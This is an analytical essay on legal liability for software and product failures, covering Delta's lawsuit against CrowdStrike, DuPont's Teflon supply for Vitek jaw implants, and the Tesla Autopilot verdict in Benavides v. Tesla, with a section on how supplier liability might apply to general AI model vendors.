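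The cap was more important for most customers. CrowdStrike's standard terms limit recovery to the fees paid. Elizabeth Burgin Waller, a lawyer at Woods Rogers, told Business Insider that customers on those terms could expect no more than a refund. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, and Delta's agreement has its own cap.

### Delta's claim

Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) gives Delta's loss as $550 million in revenue and extra costs, less $50 million saved on fuel. According to the Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), CrowdStrike's lawyer Michael Carlinsky put the company's liability at less than $10 million. If he is right about that limit, Delta can recover at most about 2% of what it says it lost.

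Delta sued in a Georgia state court in October 2024. It alleged that CrowdStrike had broken its promises to perform its services in a "thorough and workmanlike manner" and not to introduce any unauthorised "back door" into Delta's systems. Because the contract's cap applies to claims for breach of contract, Delta added claims that might fall outside it, including gross negligence, fraud and computer trespass, which under Georgia law means interfering with someone's computer without authority.

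On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's fraud claim against CrowdStrike and allowed the other remaining claims to proceed (ch-aviation, 2025). Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) gives a less accurate account, in which Delta mostly lost. Delta had already withdrawn the product liability and deceptive business practices claims that the article lists as defeated. The article also reports that the judge dismissed the fraud claims outright, but in the passage it quotes, the judge rejects only claims about statements made before 30 June 2022, when the parties' agreement took effect.

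#### Why an untested update might be gross negligence

Georgia's statute defines gross negligence as failing to take even slight care, meaning the care that anyone with common sense would take, however inattentive. A vendor can therefore make a serious and expensive mistake without being grossly negligent. Delta has to show that CrowdStrike failed to do something so basic that even a careless company would have done it.

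The single computer therefore matters a great deal to Delta's argument, because testing the file on one machine would have cost CrowdStrike almost nothing, and the company knew that a kernel error could bring down a customer's whole system. Delta adds that CrowdStrike had caused similar trouble on Linux computers a few months earlier. It also notes that CrowdStrike's chief executive was chief technology officer at the antivirus company McAfee in 2010, when a McAfee update sent Windows computers around the world into a cycle of restarts.

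The judge found these allegations sufficient. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her citing the argument about testing on one computer and a remark by CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas. While accepting a "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference, he had said that the company did something "horribly wrong". But she was applying what she called the "indulgent standards" for a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a Georgia court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and dismisses a claim only if it is certain to fail.

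CrowdStrike will have a stronger defense once the court hears evidence. It checked the file automatically, and earlier files of the same type had worked. The check was faulty, but running it arguably showed some care, and Georgia's definition requires only a little. Sentonas's remark is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone can admit to a terrible mistake without admitting that they took no precautions.

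In its trespass claim, Delta argues that CrowdStrike had no authority to install the file because Delta had declined automatic updates. The judge held that Delta had sufficiently alleged that CrowdStrike knew its access was unauthorised. CrowdStrike can reply that customers buy Falcon to receive new detection instructions quickly, and that the update setting never applied to those instructions.

#### How the cap might still apply

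Delta's attempts to avoid the contract were less successful. Under the economic loss rule, a party that has suffered only financial loss from a failed contract usually has to sue on the contract rather than for negligence. Delta argued that applying the rule would go against what the parties had intended. The judge disagreed, since both were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have excluded the rule. Her reasoning resembles the Washington court's in *Mortenson*. A claim can avoid the rule if it depends on a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as the statutory duty not to trespass on computers.

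If Delta fails to prove gross negligence, trespass or fraud, it will be left with a claim for breach of contract, and the cap will limit its damages. Even if Delta proves gross negligence, CrowdStrike can argue that the cap still applies. Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse a party from liability for gross negligence, but a cap still leaves the vendor liable for some of the loss. Delta can answer that paying 2% of a loss is barely different from paying nothing. The wording of the agreement will also matter, especially any exceptions to the cap.

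After the ruling, Carlinsky said he was confident the contract would cap any remaining claims "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". This is the prediction of CrowdStrike's own lawyer, though some reports treat it as the likely outcome. The case moved on to discovery, in which each side has to give the other its relevant documents. The court does not seem to have ruled on gross negligence or the cap since then. CrowdStrike may still settle, and other customers would then learn little about either question.

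### Delta's slow recovery

American and United were almost back to normal within three days, while Delta needed five. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's ageing computer systems and, as ASIS International reports, criticised the airline for refusing their help.

Delta replies that it has invested billions of dollars in its technology. The update disabled its backup systems along with its main ones, and its staff could not make repairs remotely, as they normally do. According to Transportation Today, they had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Delta's lawyer David Boies said in August 2024 that the offer from CrowdStrike's chief executive came too late, almost four days into the outage, when Delta had already restored its critical systems.

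This dispute is mainly about how much CrowdStrike should pay. Poor systems at Delta would have no bearing on whether CrowdStrike was careless to release an untested file. But a claimant usually cannot recover losses it could reasonably have avoided, so CrowdStrike could try to attribute the losses from the fourth and fifth days to Delta. The recovery of American and United supports that argument, but not conclusively, because the airlines may have relied on Windows and Falcon to different extents. Delta's reply about its backups can also count against it, because a backup that runs the same security software as the main system is of little use when that software fails.

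Both earlier customers faced a similar complaint. Mortenson submitted its bid after 19 error messages, and White notes that the St Albans courts never considered whether the council should have had a way to verify the count. Delta, unlike Mortenson, had no warning before its computers crashed, so the complaint against it is about preparation and repair.

In 2026 a cyber insurer refused to cover United Airlines' claim for losses from the CrowdStrike outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer told a federal court in Illinois that third parties had already compensated United in full. If that is true, some of the cost of the outage has passed from one company to another without a court deciding who was at fault.

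### The passengers

The outage left many travellers stranded, and some of them sued CrowdStrike for negligence in a federal court in Texas. They had never agreed to CrowdStrike's terms, so neither the cap nor the exclusion of aviation uses could bind them. They still lost, because the federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stops states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Courts have applied the Act to many claims under state negligence law.

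The passengers pointed out that CrowdStrike is not an airline. The court dismissed the case in June 2025, holding that suing CrowdStrike instead of the airlines "does not prevent ADA preemption" (quoted in CrowdStrike, 2025). The argument for extending the Act to vendors is that if each state could make an airline's software vendor pay for delays, the vendor would have reason to raise its prices or change what it offered airlines, which could affect service to passengers. The drawback is that a vendor protected by the Act has less reason to consider passengers, since it owes them nothing for a delay and may owe the airline only a refund.

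On 20 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). The three judges gave no reasons and did not publish the decision as a precedent, so courts elsewhere can still treat software vendors differently.

Passengers have had more success against Delta itself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed some of them to pursue a proposed class action over refunds they say Delta wrongly refused. The Supreme Court held in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) that the Act does not prevent passengers from enforcing an airline's own promises to them. The US Department of Transportation also investigated Delta's handling of the disruption after receiving more than 3,000 complaints. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the department closed the investigation in June 2026.

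The result would probably have been different if the software had injured someone. In *Hodges v. Delta Air Lines* (1995), in which a falling case of rum hurt a passenger, the full Fifth Circuit held that the Act does not block claims for physical injury arising from the operation of an aircraft. A passenger injured because of faulty flight software could therefore argue that the Act does not block a suit against the vendor.

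## A materials supplier's medical disclaimer: DuPont and the jaw implants

Unlike Mortenson and Delta, the patients injured in the 1980s by jaw implants containing Teflon had no contract with its maker, the American chemical company DuPont. DuPont sold Teflon for products ranging from frying pans to jet aircraft bearings. It had warned Vitek, the small company that made the implants, that Teflon was not made for medical use. The roles match those in a software case, with DuPont as the vendor, Vitek as the deployer and the patients as third-party victims. After Vitek went bankrupt, hundreds of patients sued DuPont, and courts had to decide who was responsible for a dangerous use that the vendor had disclaimed.

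### DuPont's warnings and Vitek's implants

In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a former DuPont scientist at Methodist Hospital in Houston, invented Proplast, a spongy Teflon and carbon implant material that body tissue could grow into. When DuPont learned of his plans, it wrote to the hospital on 13 March 1967. The federal appeals judge Bowman (1996) describes the letter in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation*. DuPont said that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the long-term studies needed to show whether it was suitable. It also cited published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints.

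DuPont required the hospital to sign a disclaimer in which the hospital agreed to rely on its own medical and legal judgment. The hospital signed a week later. Homsy replied separately that he knew the studies, that DuPont's account of them was "crucially incomplete" and that later research had solved the problems. DuPont then agreed to supply the Teflon.

According to the economists Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, DuPont had made similar statements since the 1950s, long before National Semiconductor excluded its chips from life support. Large materials companies generally sold to medical firms with warnings rather than refusing to sell.

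Homsy founded Vitek in 1969. In 1977, after Congress extended the regulation of medical devices, DuPont had him sign a policy statement requiring medical users of its plastics to "accept full responsibility for all consequences, either direct or indirect". He also agreed to follow the FDA's rules.

Vitek's jaw implant was a piece of Proplast with a thin Teflon film on one side, which was supposed to protect it from wear as the jaw moved. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's materials. The FDA authorised the implant's sale in 1983. A year earlier, it had published the view of two advisory committees that long-term trials had established Proplast's safety. Oral surgeons liked the implant, and Vitek became the leading American producer.

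By the late 1980s it was clear that the film was breaking into particles. In *Apperson v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours & Company*, Judge Cudahy (1994) records that patients alleged the implants had worn away the surrounding bone and set off immune reactions. The patients needed surgery to remove the implants, and some also needed their facial bones rebuilt. Another patient, Sarah Ashby Sawtell, attributed bone degeneration, extreme pain and five operations to her implants, according to Judge Brorby.

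In an essay for the Cato Institute, Homsy dates the first reports of jaw implants wearing out to 1986. DuPont continued to supply Vitek until November 1989, when it stopped because of the lawsuits. In January 1990 the FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against implanting any more of the devices. Vitek filed for bankruptcy that June, and the FDA ordered the devices off the market in 1991.

The patients then turned to DuPont, which could afford to pay them. Galasso and Luo found 17 suits from 1989 that named DuPont, compared with 135 from 1994. In total, 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses brought 651 suits.

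### Why the courts ruled for DuPont

In *Apperson*, which the Seventh Circuit appeals court decided under Illinois law in 1994, the patients argued that Teflon was unreasonably dangerous in a jaw implant. They also argued that DuPont should have warned them and their doctors, and should not have sold Teflon to Vitek.

The court rejected the first argument under the component-parts rule. A company that supplies a safe part or material is not liable merely because another company uses it to build something dangerous. Cudahy illustrated the rule with two examples from the commentary on section 402A of the Restatement. A company that sells coffee beans contaminated with arsenic can expect to be liable even if someone else roasts them, but a company that makes pig iron probably won't be liable if a distant buyer uses it to make a child's tricycle, for which it is unsuitable. The court treated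 Teflon like the iron because Teflon had many safe uses and nobody claimed DuPont had made it badly.

The Eighth Circuit applied the same rule in 1996 to about 280 cases from across the country. Under Bowman's opinion, a supplier can still be liable if the part is flawed, if the supplier designed it specially for the use in question, or if the supplier had some control over the design of the finished product. The rule also does not protect suppliers of inherently dangerous materials, such as asbestos, the example Cudahy gave.

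The patients replied that DuPont could foresee the danger because it knew what Vitek was making. The patients in *Apperson* said DuPont had even considered a joint marketing agreement with Vitek. Both courts thought this was not enough, because a supplier can know what a customer is building without knowing how it might fail, and a supplier with a duty to find out would need an expert in every customer's business. Bowman added that Teflon redesigned to suit a jaw would no longer be Teflon, so the mistake lay in Vitek's choice of material.

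Under a second rule, the sophisticated-purchaser doctrine, a supplier that makes sure an expert buyer understands the risks does not also have to warn the buyer's customers. The trial court in the Eighth Circuit case had relied on this doctrine as an alternative ground. The Eighth Circuit did not need it, because it held that DuPont had no duty to warn the patients under the component-parts rule.

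In *Apperson*, the Seventh Circuit relied more on what DuPont had told Vitek. It found that DuPont had told Vitek everything it knew, including the studies of failed hip implants. Homsy already knew of those studies, and Vitek knew more than DuPont about whether Teflon was suitable for a joint. The court concluded that responsibility for any further warnings had passed to Vitek.

One of the three Eighth Circuit judges dissented. He argued that the component-parts rule exists because suppliers generally do not know about the dangers of their customers' products, whereas a jury could find that DuPont did know. A chemist who had worked for DuPont for over thirty years had testified that any Teflon will fragment severely when sharp edges constantly touch and press on it. The dissenter would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew and whether it should have stopped the sales or given Vitek better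 warnings.

The dissent exposes a weakness in the majority's reasoning, because DuPont did not need to hire an expert to learn about studies it had already cited. But those studies concerned pure Teflon, and Homsy claimed to have solved the problem with a different material and design. The FDA's advisers were also satisfied with Proplast. If suppliers had to refuse every customer working on a known problem, they would prevent some successful inventions as well as some disasters.

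### How much the disclaimer mattered

Under the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, DuPont would have won even if it had never written to Homsy. The component-parts rule depends on what a supplier makes and controls, so a supplier can benefit from it without a contract term. Vitek's promise to accept full responsibility could not bind the patients, and it had little financial value to DuPont once Vitek was bankrupt.

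The disclaimer helped DuPont mainly as a warning. In *Klem v. E.I. DuPont De Nemours Co* (1994), another jaw-implant case, Judge Higginbotham mentions both the account of failed experiments and Vitek's acceptance of responsibility at the start of his opinion. In *Apperson*, the account of the experiments supported the finding that DuPont had told Vitek everything it knew. A standard high-risk-use clause, which describes no known failures, would have been weaker evidence. But the account also hurt DuPont, because the Eighth Circuit dissenter could use it to show that the company knew of the danger.

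At least one jury held DuPont liable. Jurors in Oregon awarded a patient named Judy Hoyt $468,000 because DuPont had failed to warn consumers, according to The Gray Sheet's *DuPont*, a trade-press report from around the time the company announced its withdrawal from the implant market. DuPont planned to appeal. The verdict probably did not stand, because Congress later found no final judgment against a supplier of implant materials, and Galasso and Luo report that DuPont eventually won every case that went to trial. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Hoyt v. Vitek, Inc* (1995) does not show what happened to Hoyt's verdict because, despite its title, the appeal concerned other patients. The court ruled for DuPont in their cases.

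### Why suppliers left after winning

DuPont won nearly every case, but defending them was expensive. Galasso and Luo put the cost at more than $40 million over ten years, or about $61,000 per suit, although a congressional report mentions only "several million dollars". Estimates of DuPont's revenue from the implants also differ, from less than $100 to a few thousand dollars. The lower figure may cover only the people who sued, since 1,605 implants with five cents' worth of Teflon each would come to about $80. By any of these estimates, DuPont spent far more on its defense than it earned from the implants.

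In a January 1993 letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont told its customers that it would stop supplying makers of permanent implants within about a year. It cited the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of doing business with implant makers. DuPont would still supply makers of temporary implants, but only under a contract that dealt with the business risks. Dow Chemical and the silicone maker Dow Corning had already stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, during a separate wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

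Galasso and Luo explain such decisions with a simple model. Suppose implant makers buy 1 − *p* units of a material at price *p*. The supplier can produce it for nothing but expects each unit to cost it *l* in damages, legal fees and staff time. Its profit is then (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. With no liability risk, the supplier charges 0.5 and sells 0.5 units. If *l* is 0.5, it charges 0.75 and sells half as much. If *l* is 1 or more, no price yields a profit, so the supplier leaves the implant market and keeps its other customers. Even a supplier that expects to win every lawsuit may leave, because *l* includes legal fees and staff time.

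A supplier could instead demand an indemnity from the implant maker. In an industry survey from the early 1990s, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Many of the others wanted strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had the insurance or assets to honour them. A large device maker might be able to meet these terms, but a start-up like Vitek probably could not.

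### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. According to the Act's findings, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Biomaterials Access Assurance*, suppliers were "very rarely" liable but had stopped selling some materials, partly because of litigation costs. Congress therefore focused on getting suppliers out of lawsuits sooner.

Under the bill described in the House Judiciary Committee's report *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a supplier of parts or raw materials is liable to a patient for harm from an implant only if it made or sold the implant, or supplied something that broke its contract or failed to meet agreed specifications. A supplier sued by a patient can ask the court to dismiss the case at the start. The court usually decides based on sworn written statements, and until it does, the patient has little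 or no right to demand the supplier's internal documents.

The patient can ask the court to bring the supplier back into the case within 90 days of a final judgment against the manufacturer. The court can agree only if it finds, from the evidence at trial, that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm and that the patient is unlikely to recover the full damages from the remaining defendants. The manufacturer can make a similar request if the supplier's wrongdoing should reduce the manufacturer's share of liability.

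Five Democratic members of the committee objected that the bill protected even suppliers who knew their product would injure someone. President Clinton had raised the same concern in 1996 when he vetoed a broader bill. In his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) said the new bill addressed his earlier concerns. The provision for bringing suppliers back helps, but a patient may struggle to use it without the supplier's documents. The provision also requires a judgment against the manufacturer, which may be hard to obtain if the manufacturer is bankrupt, as Vitek was.

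The dissenting members also doubted that there was a shortage, noting that a 1997 register listed several manufacturers for almost every implant supposedly at risk. This is weak evidence about the supply of materials, because manufacturers could have been using up stockpiles, as some witnesses told the Senate in 1994. But those witnesses came from the device industry and had an interest in the legislation.

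Walter and Richards note in *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1999) that the Act does not cover claims over the silicone in gel-filled breast implants. It also leaves manufacturers free to sue suppliers under their contracts. A year after the Act passed, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply.

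### What happened to implant innovation

Galasso and Luo tested whether the suppliers' fear of lawsuits had reduced innovation in implants. They grouped 46,645 American medical-device patents with application dates from 1985 to 1995 by the patent office's 2,696 narrow technical categories. They counted a category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants, and compared those categories with all other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants could themselves have discouraged inventors.

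Before 1990, implant categories averaged 0.52 fewer patents a year than non-implant categories. After 1990, non-implant categories averaged 2.06, so implant categories would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. Their actual average was about 0.56 (36%) lower. The two groups had followed similar trends until 1990, and the gap then widened each year.

The decline might have had other causes, such as patients' fear of implants or manufacturers' fear of being sued. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American firms with foreign ones, which faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials abroad. Implant patenting fell much more among the American firms. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate. Hospital data showed no significant drop in implant operations. Patenting of the polymers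 themselves did not fall significantly, even at DuPont, as one would expect if implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

Suppliers' refusals cannot fully explain the first two years of the decline. It began in 1990, but Dow did not withdraw until 1992 and DuPont did not announce its general withdrawal until 1993. Some firms may have expected trouble after DuPont cut off Vitek.

Implant patenting by American firms recovered within four or five years of the Act. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence that the Act caused the recovery, because manufacturers had also found other materials and given suppliers better indemnities. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level relative to other devices, so they conclude that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed.

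None of this shows whether patients were better or worse off. A patent shows that an invention is new, not that it is safe, and Homsy had one on Proplast. Some of the missing implants might have saved lives, while others might have failed as Vitek's did. Galasso and Luo estimate the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but their figure does not fully account for injuries that patients might have avoided because there were fewer devices.

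*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study (Galasso and Luo, 2026), examined lawsuits against device companies. It found that new product introductions fell in the categories involved in the lawsuits, but it found no such decline in other categories and no slowdown in patenting. Lawsuits against a shared supplier therefore seem to have affected a much wider range of products than lawsuits against device companies.

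### Teflon and general AI models

Suppose a small company uses a general AI model to build an app that calculates drug doses, although the model's terms exclude medical use. The app recommends a fatal dose, and the company goes bankrupt. The model vendor's position resembles DuPont's. It sells one product to customers in many industries, cannot be an expert in all of them and may earn very little from this app. It also has far more money than the company that chose the dangerous use. Galasso and Luo suggest that such conditions could lead large suppliers to withdraw from risky uses of AI and robotics.

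However, a vendor that runs its model on its own computers has far more control than DuPont did. DuPont could stop selling Teflon to Vitek, but it could not repair the film in a patient's jaw. The vendor can update the model for every customer, monitor how customers use it and cut off the dosing app immediately. The patient's family could argue that this gives the vendor some control over the finished product, which is one of the exceptions to the component-parts rule. The vendor would reply that updating a model is not the same as designing an app.

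The model would also be harder to treat as a sound component. Nobody claimed that DuPont's Teflon was substandard, but the family could call an invented dose a flaw in the model. Bowman's point that a different Teflon would not be Teflon would help the vendor less, because a vendor can often train a model to refuse dosing questions without making it useless for other work. The vendor's best answer might be that everyone knows AI models make mistakes, so the app's designer should have checked the doses independently.

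DuPont's statement that it made no medical grade of Teflon was consistent with how it sold the material. An AI company, however, often promotes the same model for many kinds of work. If the company advertises the model to doctors, a court may give less weight to a medical exclusion in its terms. If the company adapts a version for hospitals, it may also fall under the exception for parts designed for a particular use.

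The knowledgeable-buyer rule would be hard to apply to a small app company. Homsy was an expert on implants and had read the studies, but an app company may have no access to the vendor's training data or internal test results. To match what DuPont did for Vitek, the vendor would have to exclude medical use and also disclose the dosing errors it knew about.

A model that anyone can download and run is more like Teflon. The vendor can warn users and stop offering the model, but it cannot update or withdraw the copies people already have.

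## Driver warnings and a jury: Tesla's Autopilot

Unlike DuPont, Tesla can monitor its driver-assistance software, Autopilot, and update it remotely after selling a car. Tesla told drivers in writing to use Autopilot only on certain roads and to keep watching the road, but the software also worked on other roads and for drivers who often stopped paying attention. After one such driver killed a bystander, a federal jury in Miami had to decide in *Benavides v. Tesla* whether the written limits were enough.

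### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from his office in Boca Raton, about 100 miles away, with Autopilot on. He was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to get it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and badly hurt Dillon Angulo.

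Autopilot's two main functions were cruise control, which managed the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the cruise control would not exceed 45 miles per hour on Card Sound Road that night, so McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About 66 seconds before the crash, he received a message that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator, but the car continued to steer.

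The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not brake or warn McGee about them. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed, if he had been looking.

McGee had often ignored the car's prompts before. If a driver didn't respond to repeated warnings to pay attention, the car imposed a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off for the rest of the drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months. He frequently pulled over, put the car in park and then back into drive, and continued using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

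### What Tesla told drivers

The owner's manual described Autosteer as intended for use "only on highways and limited-access roads" by a fully attentive driver. Tesla also told drivers not to use it on city streets or where pedestrians or cyclists might be present, and warned that ignoring these instructions could cause injury or death. Card Sound Road is an undivided two-lane road where people often walk and park.

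Drivers saw shorter messages on the car's screen. Before using Autosteer for the first time, they had to enable it while parked and accept that they must pay attention. Each time they turned it on afterwards, the screen displayed an instruction to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

The restriction to highways resembles a high-risk-use clause, but it could not bind Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were third-party victims. Tesla could use the manual only to argue that it had warned McGee and that he was to blame.

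McGee had never read the manual. Florida courts usually reject a claim that a warning was inadequate if the user did not read it, but Judge Beth Bloom let this one go to the jury. The manual was available only on the car's touchscreen, and an expert for the victims said it was hard to use, so a jury could find Tesla partly responsible for McGee not reading it. Bloom also held that the shorter screen messages were closer to instructions than warnings, because they left out what could happen if a driver disobeyed.

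### Limits in words and limits by design

A stated limit on how a product may be used works only if the user knows about it, remembers it and obeys it. A manufacturer can also design the product to prevent a use or make it harder. With geofencing, for example, software checks a car's location and works only on approved roads. Cadillac was already using geofencing in 2019 for Super Cruise, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

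Tesla's software capped the car's speed at 45 mph on Card Sound Road because it was not a highway or limited-access road. The software could therefore detect that the car was on a kind of road for which Tesla did not intend Autosteer. Tesla used that information to limit the car's speed but not to keep Autosteer off, and McGee could override the cap by pressing the accelerator.

Strikeouts were another design limit, but a weak one, because a driver could clear them in moments. Alan Moore, an engineering expert for the victims, suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. This would have needed no new sensors or maps, since the car already counted them.

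Design limits also have drawbacks. A geofence blocks careful drivers as well as careless ones, and some careful drivers might be safer using the feature. Tesla (2025) argues that geofencing suited Cadillac's system because it relied on maps, whereas Autopilot followed lane markings and left the driver to judge the conditions. The company adds that restricting Autopilot to approved roads would have reduced the data it collected for future safety improvements. If so, Tesla benefited when drivers used Autopilot on roads the manual excluded.

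### The case for each side

Florida law gives victims two ways to prove a defective design. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The first test covers any use the maker could reasonably foresee, even one it warned against. McGee's 23 strikeouts made it hard for Tesla to argue that his inattention was unforeseeable.

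The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, monitored drivers better and made the car warn or brake when it detected the junction and the Tahoe. The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates crashes, had recommended the first two measures to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017. Tesla did not reply, but it says the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, later rejected the recommendations.

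The lawyers also blamed Tesla's marketing. In a 2016 advertisement, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). He had expected the car to warn him and brake if it detected something ahead.

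There was little evidence that marketing misled McGee himself. Nothing showed that he had seen the advertisement or heard Musk's statements, and he said Musk had not influenced his decision to buy the car. Mary Cummings, another expert for the victims, had no data showing that the name Autopilot confused drivers. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Bloom still considered Tesla's statements relevant to whether an ordinary consumer would recognise the danger of relying on Autopilot. She dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation because the victims themselves had not relied on anything Tesla said.

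Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. He admitted that he was responsible for driving safely even with Autopilot on and that he knew it would not stop for stop signs. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, meaning it could steer and control speed but the driver still had to watch the road. The standards body SAE also left drivers of such cars to decide when to use each feature. Even Moore accepted that McGee might have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had crashed at the same junction.

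Tesla also argued that it had met the standards of the time. It said more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only one used geofencing and only four had cameras to monitor the driver. It tested the best-rated cars of that year and found none could have avoided this crash. It said automatic brakes were meant for vehicles directly ahead in the same lane, and brakes that reacted to objects beside the road might stop the car for no reason and cause other crashes.

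These points are a good answer to the claim about braking but a less convincing one to the claim about strikeouts, because a longer suspension did not require technology that other carmakers lacked. A suspension would not have prevented McGee from using his phone, but he might have been less willing to take his eyes off the road if he had been steering the car himself.

### The verdict

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports, $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla owed 33% of this, or about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total was about $243 million.

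Florida law generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of compensatory damages, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share. He had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

The verdict does not show which of the alleged defects persuaded the jury, so it is a poor guide to whether every carmaker needs a geofence. For the same reason, Tesla argues on appeal that it should get a new trial if even one of the theories the jury considered lacks sufficient evidence.

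### The appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The case was still pending in July 2026, and the court does not seem to have ruled since.

Several business groups supported Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that consumers in 2019 did not expect geofencing or driver cameras, and that nobody needs a warning about driving without looking. They also say companies may leave out a safety feature if including it obliges them to add several more. This concern is reasonable, but they overstate the facts when they say McGee "overrode every safety feature". Both sides agreed before trial that Autopilot was still engaged to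 some degree.

The groups also cite a news article on why warning labels may be pointless. If consumers ignore most warnings, a manufacturer has good reason not to add more. But that also weakens Tesla's reliance on the warnings it gave and strengthens the case for a limit that works even if nobody reads the manual.

The punitive damages may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limited government, argues that Florida reserves them for conduct close to manslaughter, and that Tesla cannot have been that reckless because the company followed industry standards and kept improving Autopilot. The Foundation relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash.

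Even if Tesla must pay punitive damages, the amount could fall. Tesla's motion relies on a Florida statute that limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, though Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) attributes the proposed cap to a pretrial agreement. Tesla wants the court to triple only its own $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million. Tripling the full $129 million in compensatory damages would leave the award unchanged. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than its $42.6 million share. Without punitive damages, Tesla would owe less than the $60 million settlement it rejected.

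The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or apply the three-to-one cap, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 (2026). The outlet adds that a Florida senator proposed a bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driver-assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March 2026.

### The recall and driver monitoring

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States and strengthened some of Autopilot's design limits. NHTSA had found that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for how much of the driving it did. In many of the crashes NHTSA examined, drivers had braked or steered late or not at all. NHTSA also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver was not in control.

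Tesla sent the changes to cars as a software update, which made alerts more prominent and suspended drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cummings thought the update would "probably" have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended from Autosteer that day. Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for.

NHTSA soon opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked, citing 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. These crashes show that the update did not solve the problem. Determining whether it helped would require comparing crash rates before and after the update, for similar drivers and roads.

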